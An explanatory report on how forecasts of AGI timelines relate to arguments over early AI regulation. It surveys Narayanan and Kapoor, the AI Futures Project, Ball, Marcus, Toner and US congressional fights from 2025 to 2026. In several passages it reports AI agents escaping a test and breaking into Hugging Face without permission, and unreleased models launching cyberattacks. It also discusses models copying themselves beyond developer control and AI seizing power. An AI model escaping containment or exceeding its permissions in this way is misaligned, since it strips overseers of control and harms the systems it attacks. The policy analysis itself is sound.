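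The guide says that impacts will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 is no reason to agree with the thesis. Even an AI that improved its own design would face external limits. For example, it couldn't give itself a ten-year record of safe driving or a hospital's trust. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would therefore hold even if highly capable AI arrived early, although people often cite them as the leading voices for long timelines.

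### From slow effects to resilience

If AI causes harm mainly when people use it, governments can intervene at many points after a laboratory has built it. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with phishing, in which a fraudster tricks someone into revealing a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief, so its developer can't reliably prevent the fraud by changing the model. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack whichever model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from attacks and accidents that nobody can predict in detail. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to restrict powerful AI to a few actors through measures such as licences and bans on downloadable models.

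They also doubt that anyone can calculate whether the benefits of a drastic restriction would outweigh its harms. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from a long record of past ones, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. There is no such record or precise model for an AI catastrophe, so people have to judge its probability for themselves, and their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does terrible harm by acting against its users' intentions, a "speculative" risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They also hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

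Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published a related warning in reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted superintelligence within a few years. It argued that governments that believe his prediction can justify almost anything to build it first, including nationalising the laboratories or excluding foreign researchers. Such moves could stifle the collaboration that safety work needs, so belief in a mistaken short timeline can itself do harm.

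The last argument is that licensing would make abuse of AI more likely, because it would leave the most powerful systems with a few companies and the governments that supervise them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who make this argument, worry more about people using AI for their own ends, such as terrorism, undermining democracy or exploiting workers, than about AI escaping control.

They nevertheless support a good deal of regulation, including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and safety rules wherever market incentives fall short. They praise the regulators of self-driving cars, whose power to revoke licences kept companies careful, and the curbs on automated trading that followed the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. A legal scholar points out in a Jotwell review that their argument doesn't extend to laws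 against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which they published in May 2026, makes clearer what they oppose. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept chip export controls as a modest measure, and think government testing before release could help if it gave defenders more time. Amodei's November plan, under which the government could block a model's training or release, meets the first two criteria but not the third, since Congress would have to pass it. Any anticipatory regulation meets the first by definition, so in their terms it needs a stronger justification but isn't ruled out.

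The 2026 essay also limits how far slow adoption should reassure anyone. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal can use a new model the day it appears. On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue instead that defenders can benefit from AI at least as much as attackers if governments invest in defence. They concede that the US government has mostly failed to do so. This is a serious problem for their position, because defences also take time to build. Protecting thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies might take longer than licensing five AI laboratories. If powerful hacking tools are close, a government that follows their advice has to start just as early as one that follows Amodei's.

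### The argument in the White House

White House advisers made a cruder case in August 2025, within weeks of GPT-5's disappointing launch. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, posted on August 9 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the full post in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks wrote that the pessimists had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave its rivals far behind. Instead, he said, five major American companies kept overtaking one another with models of similar ability. He called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

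His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong" in a post quoted in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* (Mowshowitz, 2025). Mowshowitz complained that people were using such claims to make policy as though AGI were certainly decades away. He compared this reasoning to that of someone who is warned in 1906 of a growing risk of war between the great powers and concludes in 1911 that the danger has passed. In an earlier post on GPT-5, he had warned that the botched launch could mislead decision-makers in Washington. Even Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, expected AGI in roughly 8 to 15 years.

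A single product launch couldn't show that AGI was far away, so Krishnan's claim was unsupported when he made it. Sacks had better evidence, but for a narrower claim. Close competition among laboratories is evidence against the theory that one of them had already begun runaway self-improvement. It is weak evidence about whether one might do so in 2028, and Sacks himself wrote that the situation could change. He also welcomed competition for a reason unrelated to timelines. He thought the most likely dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship, and that several strong companies would make this harder.

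Sacks's later arguments relied less on how fast AI was advancing. By November 2025 he was attacking the motives of people who warned about AI, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning the public against it (Roytburg, 2025). In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could cost America the AI race (Fortune, 2026). In September, Constantin reports, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down on their own but should stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". His opposition to an approval regime outlasted the argument that AGI was overhyped, which suggests that it never depended mainly on when AGI would arrive.

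The administration's position also shifted. Trump had revoked President Biden's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term. But in May 2026 officials were considering safety standards for new models, as Platformer reported in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. They changed course because Anthropic's Mythos model was skilled enough at developing cyberattacks to convince the government that it threatened national security. Officials could see what an existing model was able to do, so they didn't need to settle when AGI would arrive.

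### What early rules could cost

Critics of early regulation commonly argue that it targets the wrong things, gives established companies an advantage, sacrifices benefits, and leaves restrictions in place after they are no longer needed. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Early rules may be aimed at the wrong things because lawmakers have to define a technology that is still changing. For example, a law that labels all AI in hiring or insurance "high-risk" may impose the same duties on a system that rejects applicants as on one that merely reads scanned forms. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about laws that classify decisions only as automated or not automated. Under such a law, a company that invented a good method of partial human supervision would gain nothing from it, since it would face the same duties as a company with no supervision.

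The EU's late addition of duties for general-purpose models is good evidence of this problem, although lawmakers made the change before the AI Act became law. Similarly, after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have criminalised posting any bomb-making instructions online, but the version Congress passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. In both cases lawmakers corrected the error during the ordinary legislative process. That is some reassurance about statutes, but not about emergency orders, which do not go through that process.

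The fear that rules will entrench established companies extends well beyond opponents of regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but also didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the charge that safety warnings are a scheme to shut out competitors. He notes that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that in a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Alexander gives a strong reply about motives, but not one that addresses Sacks's complaint about fixed costs.

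Evidence that rules would entrench large companies comes mostly from analogy, since the United States does not license frontier models. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. If a few approved models supported most software, a flaw in one could spread the same way. The AI Futures Project replies that most proposals to regulate AI exempt open-source projects, and that rules aimed at the largest companies would reduce the concentration of power.

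Of the harms that early regulation can do, lost benefits are the hardest to measure, because nobody can count products that never existed. Narayanan and Kapoor mention nuclear power, which many people think was severely limited by a backlash over safety. But this example also supports early regulation, because if fear of accidents caused the backlash, stricter safety rules at the start might have saved the industry. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that clear rules can speed adoption. Drone registrations rose quickly after American regulators set requirements in 2016, and a 2000 law recognising electronic signatures helped online commerce grow.

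Security is a more direct example because attackers and software owners can use the same model to find flaws. Platformer reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120. Blocking the expansion might avoid some danger, but it would also keep about 70 companies from using the model to find flaws in their own software.

Encryption controls are the clearest case of a restriction that outlived its reasons. The US government limited exports of encryption software, proposed that every encryption product give officials a way in, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations removed the controls only after a long fight, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI controls would be harder to limit. Nuclear weapons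 require uranium, which is a physical bottleneck, but knowledge of how to build AI is widespread and training costs are falling, so a government determined to keep dangerous models scarce would have to keep extending its powers.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the forecasters behind AI 2027. They expect AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become capable enough to overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. For instance, they note that a human teenager can learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours of practice. Self-driving cars needed decades because current AI learns inefficiently from experience, and future AI might not. This weakens the claim that feedback from the real world must always be slow, though a company would still have to persuade regulators and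 passengers that its fast-learning system was safe.

On adoption, the group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious institutions, while the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted. Doctors can open ChatGPT without a hospital's approval. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide disputes what such numbers mean. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

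Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about hospitals and law firms, since people can use a tool widely without handing decisions over to it. But the AI Futures Project has a stronger argument about other adopters. AI laboratories matter most in its scenario, followed by government and the military. Laboratories have expert staff, few regulators and strong incentives to use their newest models immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and their evidence from hospitals is a poor guide to how fast a laboratory can adopt its own product.

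The group also rejects the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI catastrophe with nuclear war, which they treat as a more familiar kind of risk. Yet forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The group's main example is early March 2020, when some commentators thought a global pandemic was too uncertain to act on because it required several unproven assumptions. Being unsure whether a danger is real does not justify acting as if it isn't. The pandemic comparison is limited, however, because governments in 2020 knew from earlier outbreaks roughly what would help, while nobody has comparable experience of controlling a superintelligence.

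The last objection is the most relevant to timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to plan for what comes after the advanced AI they describe, just as people at the start of the Industrial Revolution couldn't usefully have planned for electricity. They give no date, so the AI Futures Project infers a gap of perhaps 50 to 100 years. The group argues that even then the danger would fall on today's children, and that people regularly regret that earlier generations ignored slow problems such as climate change, antibiotic resistance and public debt.

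This shows that distance alone doesn't justify doing nothing. But the comparison works best for problems whose causes people already understood, such as debt. An official in 1800 who worried about electricity could have trained engineers and paid for research, but could hardly have written a sensible electrical code. The reply therefore supports early preparation more than early detailed rules. The two groups mostly agree on preparation, and the AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies".

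### How the 2025 expectations have fared

The economic forecast has held up best. By spring 2026, US growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable to automation. Narayanan and Kapoor take these figures from the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety. However, the AI 2027 team expects the largest economic effects only after AI has automated AI research, so a calm labour market in 2026 does little to show which view is right. Sacks's observation about close competition has also held up. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor still put downloadable models at most a few months behind the best closed ones.

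Their call for resilience has also gained support. In July, Jackson (2026) argued in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

One incident has weakened the idea that the danger comes from deployment. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that an AI would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone gave it consequential ones. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without permission, after escaping from a test. The damage was limited, and better isolation, the kind of external control Narayanan and Kapoor favour, might have prevented it. But inspections of hospitals and banks wouldn't have caught the escape, so the incident strengthens the case for some oversight inside the laboratories.

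Krishnan's claim has held up least well, since many forecasters now expect AGI sooner than they did when he said the idea that it was imminent had been proven wrong. OpenAI's figures on delegated research tasks also cast doubt on the guide's statement that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, although people still direct the work. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in a footnote to the guide that their entire thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By their own account, then, evidence from inside the laboratories should count against their thesis more than any benchmark score.

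## Views that break the usual pairing

Dean Ball has argued against most attempts to regulate AI in advance, even though he thinks superintelligence will probably arrive within twenty years. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, doubts that AGI is close but has wanted a federal AI agency since at least 2023.

Ball told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that the chance of superintelligence within twenty years was 80–90%. He had recently left the White House, where he was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Marcus said on the Keen On America podcast that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and perhaps not by 2050, but he was confident it would by 2100.

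| | For early oversight | Against it, or wary of it |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | **Dario Amodei:** a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 (February 2025); government power to block training and release (November 2026). **Daniel Kokotajlo:** median of 2030 for advanced AI (early 2026); a US–China agreement to delay superintelligence (July 2026) | **Dean Ball:** 80–90% chance of superintelligence within 20 years (September 2025); no mandatory safety standards yet (February 2026). **Dario Amodei, earlier:** powerful AI in one or two years, but start with transparency laws (early 2026) |
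| Long timelines | **Gary Marcus:** AGI perhaps not by 2050; an AI agency (2023 and September 2026). **Helen Toner:** even a "long" timeline leaves little time to prepare (April 2025) | **Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor:** decades before AI transforms the economy (April 2025); a high bar for restrictions before anyone has demonstrated harm (May 2026) |

The rows are approximate. Ball gave no median, and his estimate is compatible with a median about ten years away. He belongs in the top row mainly because he takes very fast progress seriously. Marcus has also given earlier dates. One estimate, from around August 2025, was 8 to 15 years, which would put him between the rows. Toner's essay doesn't include a forecast of her own.

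### Ball's reasons for waiting

Ball mainly worries that early rules are hard to undo. Suppose Congress restricted downloadable models to prevent an AI from escaping control, and the real danger turned out to be a single AI company with a $50 trillion valuation. The law would have weakened the competitors best placed to limit that company's power. Ball told Wiblin he wasn't sure whether downloadable models were good or bad overall, and he considers this uncertainty a reason not to legislate ambitiously yet.

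Fast progress strengthens part of Ball's argument. Future systems might learn on the job by keeping a longer and longer record of their work, or by continually changing their weights, the internal numbers that store what a model has learned. If the weights keep changing, a test before release could soon be out of date. A legislature that chose its testing rules before knowing which method developers would use might have to rewrite them. Ball also expects AGI to transform government, so he sees little point in extending old agencies to supervise AGI.

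In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in February 2026, Ball described two extremes that automated AI research might produce. At the slow end, noticeably better models would appear every one or two months, rather than every three or four as they did then. At the fast end, superintelligence would arrive within a few months to a couple of years after automated research began in earnest. Ball considered both possible, but he still opposed mandatory safety standards for frontier models and cybersecurity rules for the companies that build them, because he thought officials would probably make existing practices worse.

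He does support some oversight. He opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, in 2024, but backed its successor, SB 53, in 2025 after "reasoning" models had impressed him. SB 53 requires large developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Ball compares this to a law that makes Walmart publish its accounts but provides no auditors to check them. Within 24 hours of an OpenAI release in February, a watchdog group accused the company of breaking SB 53, and no trusted body existed to settle the argument. Ball wants private organisations, under federal supervision, to verify that companies follow their own safety plans. (He has disclosed a small stake in an AI insurance startup, and he suggests that insurers could require such verification.)

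Ball also argued, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), that frontier laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. Regulators could identify those developers by their research spending, which companies track carefully because it is tax-deductible. A company remains easy to identify even if it replaces its models every month, so this kind of law should stay useful longer than one that defines a dangerous model by the computing power used to train it.

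By June 2026 Dean Ball was proposing that government-certified auditors check each laboratory against its published safety framework, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. This is close to regulating AI in advance, though it leaves companies to write most of the rules. That month he also announced that he was joining OpenAI. He told The Cognitive Revolution, in *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he was interested in having antitrust officials state publicly that they would not treat narrow coordination on a slowdown as a cartel. OpenAI has gone further by asking for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, as Lehane (2026) explained in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

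Ball's most recent prediction weakens his own case for waiting. In an October lecture, covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said he expected much of frontier AI governance to "be built in a state of crisis". Waiting is attractive if lawmakers will have more knowledge and time later. In an emergency, they would know more but have less time to think, and their mistakes could be just as hard to undo as mistakes in rules written early.

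In early 2026, Amodei took a milder version of Ball's position. He expected powerful AI within one or two years, but wanted to begin with transparency laws because overly prescriptive rules could become "safety theater". The evidence companies disclosed would then help lawmakers write binding laws. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected that his timeline left too little time for this sequence, since Congress would have to complete two rounds of legislation before the danger arrived. By June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, although his timeline had changed far less than his policy.

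### Long timelines and support for rules

Marcus thinks that today's AI is unreliable and that companies are deploying it anyway. In a talk described by Zuckerman (2025), he said that chatbots handle novel situations very badly when they have little information, and he objected that society was organising itself around one experimental technology. He answered companies that call regulation an obstacle to innovation by pointing to aircraft, since a machine can kill people without being brilliant. A year later, he warned that AI would cost lives and that the White House's reliance on self-policing left infrastructure vulnerable (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

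Marcus thinks powerful AI is still distant, but he doesn't favour only mild rules. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to pause AI development and ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed the bill because it neglected current harms and because a permanent ban by the United States alone would leave the country behind. But he said a temporary pause, even one lasting years, might be necessary. He also praised a proposal to let developers go beyond today's frontier only after showing an independent authority that they could control the result, which could block the next generation of models. Marcus is therefore open to a stricter rule than Amodei, who expects powerful AI much sooner but opposes a general pause.

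In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) also disputes the view, popular among Sacks and his allies, that holding companies liable for damage makes regulation unnecessary. He supports liability but argues that it is pointless without rules suited to AI. To decide whether a company was careless, a court has to know what a careful developer would have done, and a safety rule can provide that standard.

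Other critics regard predictions of imminent AGI as marketing. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, describes claims about transformative AI as central to the companies' sales pitch to investors. These critics usually want lawmakers to address existing harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance and poor working conditions. Strictly speaking, rules against demonstrated harms aren't anticipatory, so someone can support a great deal of AI regulation without accepting any forecast. But suspicion about the companies' motives doesn't establish when AGI will arrive. One forum author who shared that suspicion took no position on dates and asked only that lawmakers consult researchers across the field before relying on predictions by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

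By autumn 2026, people could also argue for oversight inside the laboratories without relying on a forecast. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) starts from that summer's cyberattacks by unreleased models, which hit Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research. Their proposal leads to some of the same inspections that Amodei wants, but they justify those inspections with accidents that have already occurred.

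Toner, who once sat on OpenAI's board, addresses people with long timelines more directly. Before ChatGPT, she writes, a "short" timeline meant a real chance of extremely advanced AI within ten or twenty years. This was a bold claim, and one 2016 essay took 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10% chance by 2036. People with short timelines argued that safety research, better security and international agreements might take decades, so work should begin immediately. Their opponents saw no sign that such AI would arrive within, say, thirty years and preferred to focus on existing problems. Toner considers both positions reasonable for their time.

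Since then the meaning of "long" has changed. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Toner (2025) argues that people who now call themselves sceptics often expect human-level AI in the 2030s or soon after, which once counted as alarmingly early. If an expected wait of ten or twenty years was a good reason to start preparing in 2016, it still is. If an American law begun in January 2027 followed the EU AI Act's schedule, its main duties would apply from about mid-2033. Regulators would then have less than four years to find and correct their mistakes if advanced AI arrived in 2037.

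A commenter replied that timelines had shortened mainly in technology circles. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they laughed and said not in their lifetimes. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel partly supports the commenter, since even its experts had an overall median after 2050. Toner's argument works well against someone who says "only 2040", but someone who sincerely expects 2080 can reject it.

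It also supports some kinds of preparation better than others. The measures on Toner's list, including better ways to measure and understand AI, independent verification and more technical staff in government, mostly build capacity. In a *Rising Tide* piece from the same month, Toner (2025) called nonproliferation the wrong approach to AI misuse. She preferred to strengthen society's defences during "adaptation buffers", the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Her position on restrictions is therefore closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than it appears in the table.

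### Dates as a distraction

A leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier development, thinks people should talk much less about timelines. In a forum post written after *AI 2027* appeared, the leader argued that the danger had clearly been too high and too close for at least two years, so new forecasts changed nothing important. The leader also argued that people who plan around a median forecast make bad choices. For example, they may abandon a project that would be most useful in 2029 and spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse. The leader thinks a pause would make sense under many forecasts because it doesn't depend on exactly how capable AI has become.

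But "too close" already implies a rough timeline. Someone who believed that dangerous AI was sixty years away would expect a pause to forgo decades of benefits for little immediate gain in safety. The campaigner has a good case for not reacting to every revision of a year or two, but not for ignoring the difference between five years and fifty. A commenter added that most officials don't yet believe powerful AI is near, and that careful forecasts have helped persuade some of them to take its risks seriously.

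Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, similarly argued in a 2022 post that the right actions were mostly the same under different timelines and that further forecasting had limited value. He and his colleagues had been confident that AI would become much better at generating language and images between 2020 and 2022, but knowing this had not helped them prepare much. They still had to examine each system once it existed, coordinate with other organisations and alert people who had ignored the earlier forecasts. A copy of the post on one forum now opens with a note disowning it.

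The experience shows that a correct date does little to help a government decide what to do. It is weaker evidence that dates don't matter, because society could respond to the faults of those early systems after seeing them. That might not be possible with a system that could escape control.

### Four premises that can reverse the conclusion

Two senators who both expect advanced AI in 2030 could still take opposite positions on early oversight if they disagree about how severe the harm would be, whether rules would help, how far to trust the government, or what rival countries would do.

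Views on regulating AI in advance also depend on how severe people expect the harm to be. A senator who fears that AGI will arrive in 2030 and seize control within weeks has reason to want government powers in place beforehand. Ball doubts this scenario because physical infrastructure takes decades to build, and because he thinks an AI seeking power would more likely get rich by producing useful things, as corporations do, than stage a violent uprising. If he is right, Congress would have longer to respond after 2030. However, a slow loss of human influence could also be permanent, and each step might look too small or too profitable to stop. Someone who doesn't expect AGI until 2060 won't want to wait until then to regulate if they think present systems can kill people.

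People who expect powerful AI soon can still disagree about regulating it in advance if they disagree about whether early rules would help. A short timeline is a reason to give officials power quickly if they can recognise a dangerous model, but if they would force companies to replace good precautions with bad ones, starting early would only do damage sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic both thought very powerful AI might be close, and OpenAI was aiming to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, but in June 2026 they disagreed about how much power to give whoever judges a model. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's framework could not block a model's deployment, while Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a deployment.

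**Trust in government.** Sacks mocked Amodei's proposals as a "DMV for AI", after the state driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Ball's objection is more serious, because he fears that officials would abuse their power as well as use it clumsily. In June 2026 the Trump administration signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of advanced models and imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw models from the public, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) describe in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that the controls came with about 90 minutes' notice. The reviews alarmed him even more, because intelligence agencies would run most of the 30-day process and keep its details classified, so they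 might test models the public didn't know existed against standards nobody could disclose.

In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball also argues that every week of delay is expensive for companies, because they recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the first few months after release, before rivals catch up.

These events can support the opposite conclusion. Ball had called the White House's earlier intervention over Mythos "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* agrees that the intervention was a poor solution but blames the lack of actual regulation. Officials had no specific authority to block the model and no fixed thresholds for blocking it, and Anthropic complied partly to avoid worsening its relationship with them. A law could have defined the danger, limited the officials' powers and given Anthropic a way to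 appeal. So someone who distrusts the government and expects powerful AI soon has a reason to want a statute early, because the government may take the same power without one.

PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) reported that on September 29, 2026, after meeting technology executives, President Trump said the United States must not lose its lead over China. He gave no date, but a short timeline makes his claim more urgent. If the first country to build advanced AI in 2030 would gain a lasting military advantage, even a one-year delay could be disastrous. But if neither country could control what it built, arriving first would be no advantage, and the same date would be a reason to negotiate limits quickly.

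The value of a lead also depends on how good the technology is. In his 2025 talk, Marcus mocked the idea that chatbots would help China invade Taiwan, asking whether it would drown the island in badly written boilerplate. Yet he later opposed the Sanders–Casar ban partly because it would leave the United States behind. The two positions are consistent if current chatbots offer little military advantage but later kinds of AI might offer a great deal. A country could then regulate today's products strictly without losing much, but would lose more by permanently giving up research that might produce their replacements.

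## How arguments about timing have run in the US Congress

If lawmakers' positions on AI depended on their timelines, members of Congress who wanted early rules would say that powerful AI was near, those who wanted to wait would say it was far off, and both groups would change their positions as forecasts changed. Two recent fights provide a rough test. In 2025 Congress considered banning state AI laws for ten years, and in September 2026 a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off a rush of proposals to control the most advanced systems.

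### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI. Its supporters, led in the Senate by Ted Cruz of Texas, argued that companies couldn't follow fifty different sets of rules and that trying to would help China catch up. Congress had no federal rules ready to replace the state ones.

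Dario Amodei made the clearest argument from dates in *Anthropic C.E.O.: Don't Let A.I. Companies off the Hook*, a New York Times article of June 5, 2025. He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and wrote that "in 10 years, all bets are off". On that forecast, the states would have been unable to act throughout the period when the danger was likely to appear. He also objected, regardless of when AI arrived, that nobody would be making rules for it if states couldn't act and Congress hadn't. He wanted Congress to require transparency from the companies instead.

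Someone can also think a ten-year moratorium is too long without expecting powerful AI soon. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill, then announced that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill. She argued from uncertainty, writing on X that "we have no idea" what AI will be capable of in the next ten years. But in the same post she called the moratorium a violation of states' rights, so her opposition wasn't only about AI's pace.

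Most of the opposition had little to do with how fast AI was advancing. Forty attorneys general from both parties defended laws their states had already passed, such as those on deepfakes. Seventeen Republican governors objected that Congress would take away states' power to protect their citizens. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, warned that technology companies would keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Tennessee, which has a large music industry, had passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of singers' voices.

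The length of the moratorium seems to have mattered little to Blackburn in the Senate negotiations. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to cut it from ten years to five and to exempt some laws, including those on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. A law would have been exempt only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Anyone who shared Amodei's two-year forecast would have found five years almost as bad as ten. But when Blackburn backed out the next day, her objection was that the exemptions still wouldn't protect children and musicians. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

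The Senate was less united than that vote suggests. Cruz voted for removal after his deal collapsed, so the 99 included senators who still wanted to override state laws.

The AI companies were divided too, and their timelines don't explain why. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the moratorium. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, had said that AGI could arrive within five years. Anthropic also had leaders with fairly short timelines, but it opposed the moratorium.

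### Coxon's resignation and the bills of September 2026

Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, giving up his equity, to warn the public about AI. On September 8, 2026, he posted that the people building it believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years. Dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI.

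It is hard to tell whether the dates in these warnings moved lawmakers, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face less than two months before the dates appeared. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was already using the break-in to argue for new rules on containing AI (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A member who demanded action in September could have been responding to the forecast, the break-in or both.

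Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, argued from the incidents. Their bill would make the Energy Department set up a programme to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. In mid-September they asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that recent hacking by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The senators had introduced the bill in September 2025, before the hacking, so the hacking can't have been what first convinced them. They seem to have thought that an event would persuade their colleagues better than a forecast.

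On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a way to shut down any advanced model sold in the United States. He sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul thought Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

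This was the nearest Congress came to a direct argument about timing, though neither senator's case rested on a date. Paul told reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day's floor session, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). That is a sensible objection to a hasty vote even if AGI is a year away, and Kennedy could have met part of it by narrowing his bill. But Paul's alternative, a study, is safe only if there is time to finish it and then legislate. Paul's position and Kennedy's impatience therefore both depend on timelines that neither senator stated.

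Kennedy would have left control of the switch to the companies. A House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Although Moran sponsored the stronger bill, he was among the calmer voices responding to Coxon's warning, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and calling for prudent policymaking. Neither switch would do much once a model had copied itself onto computers its developer didn't control, which is an argument for adding containment rules like those Subramanyam wanted.

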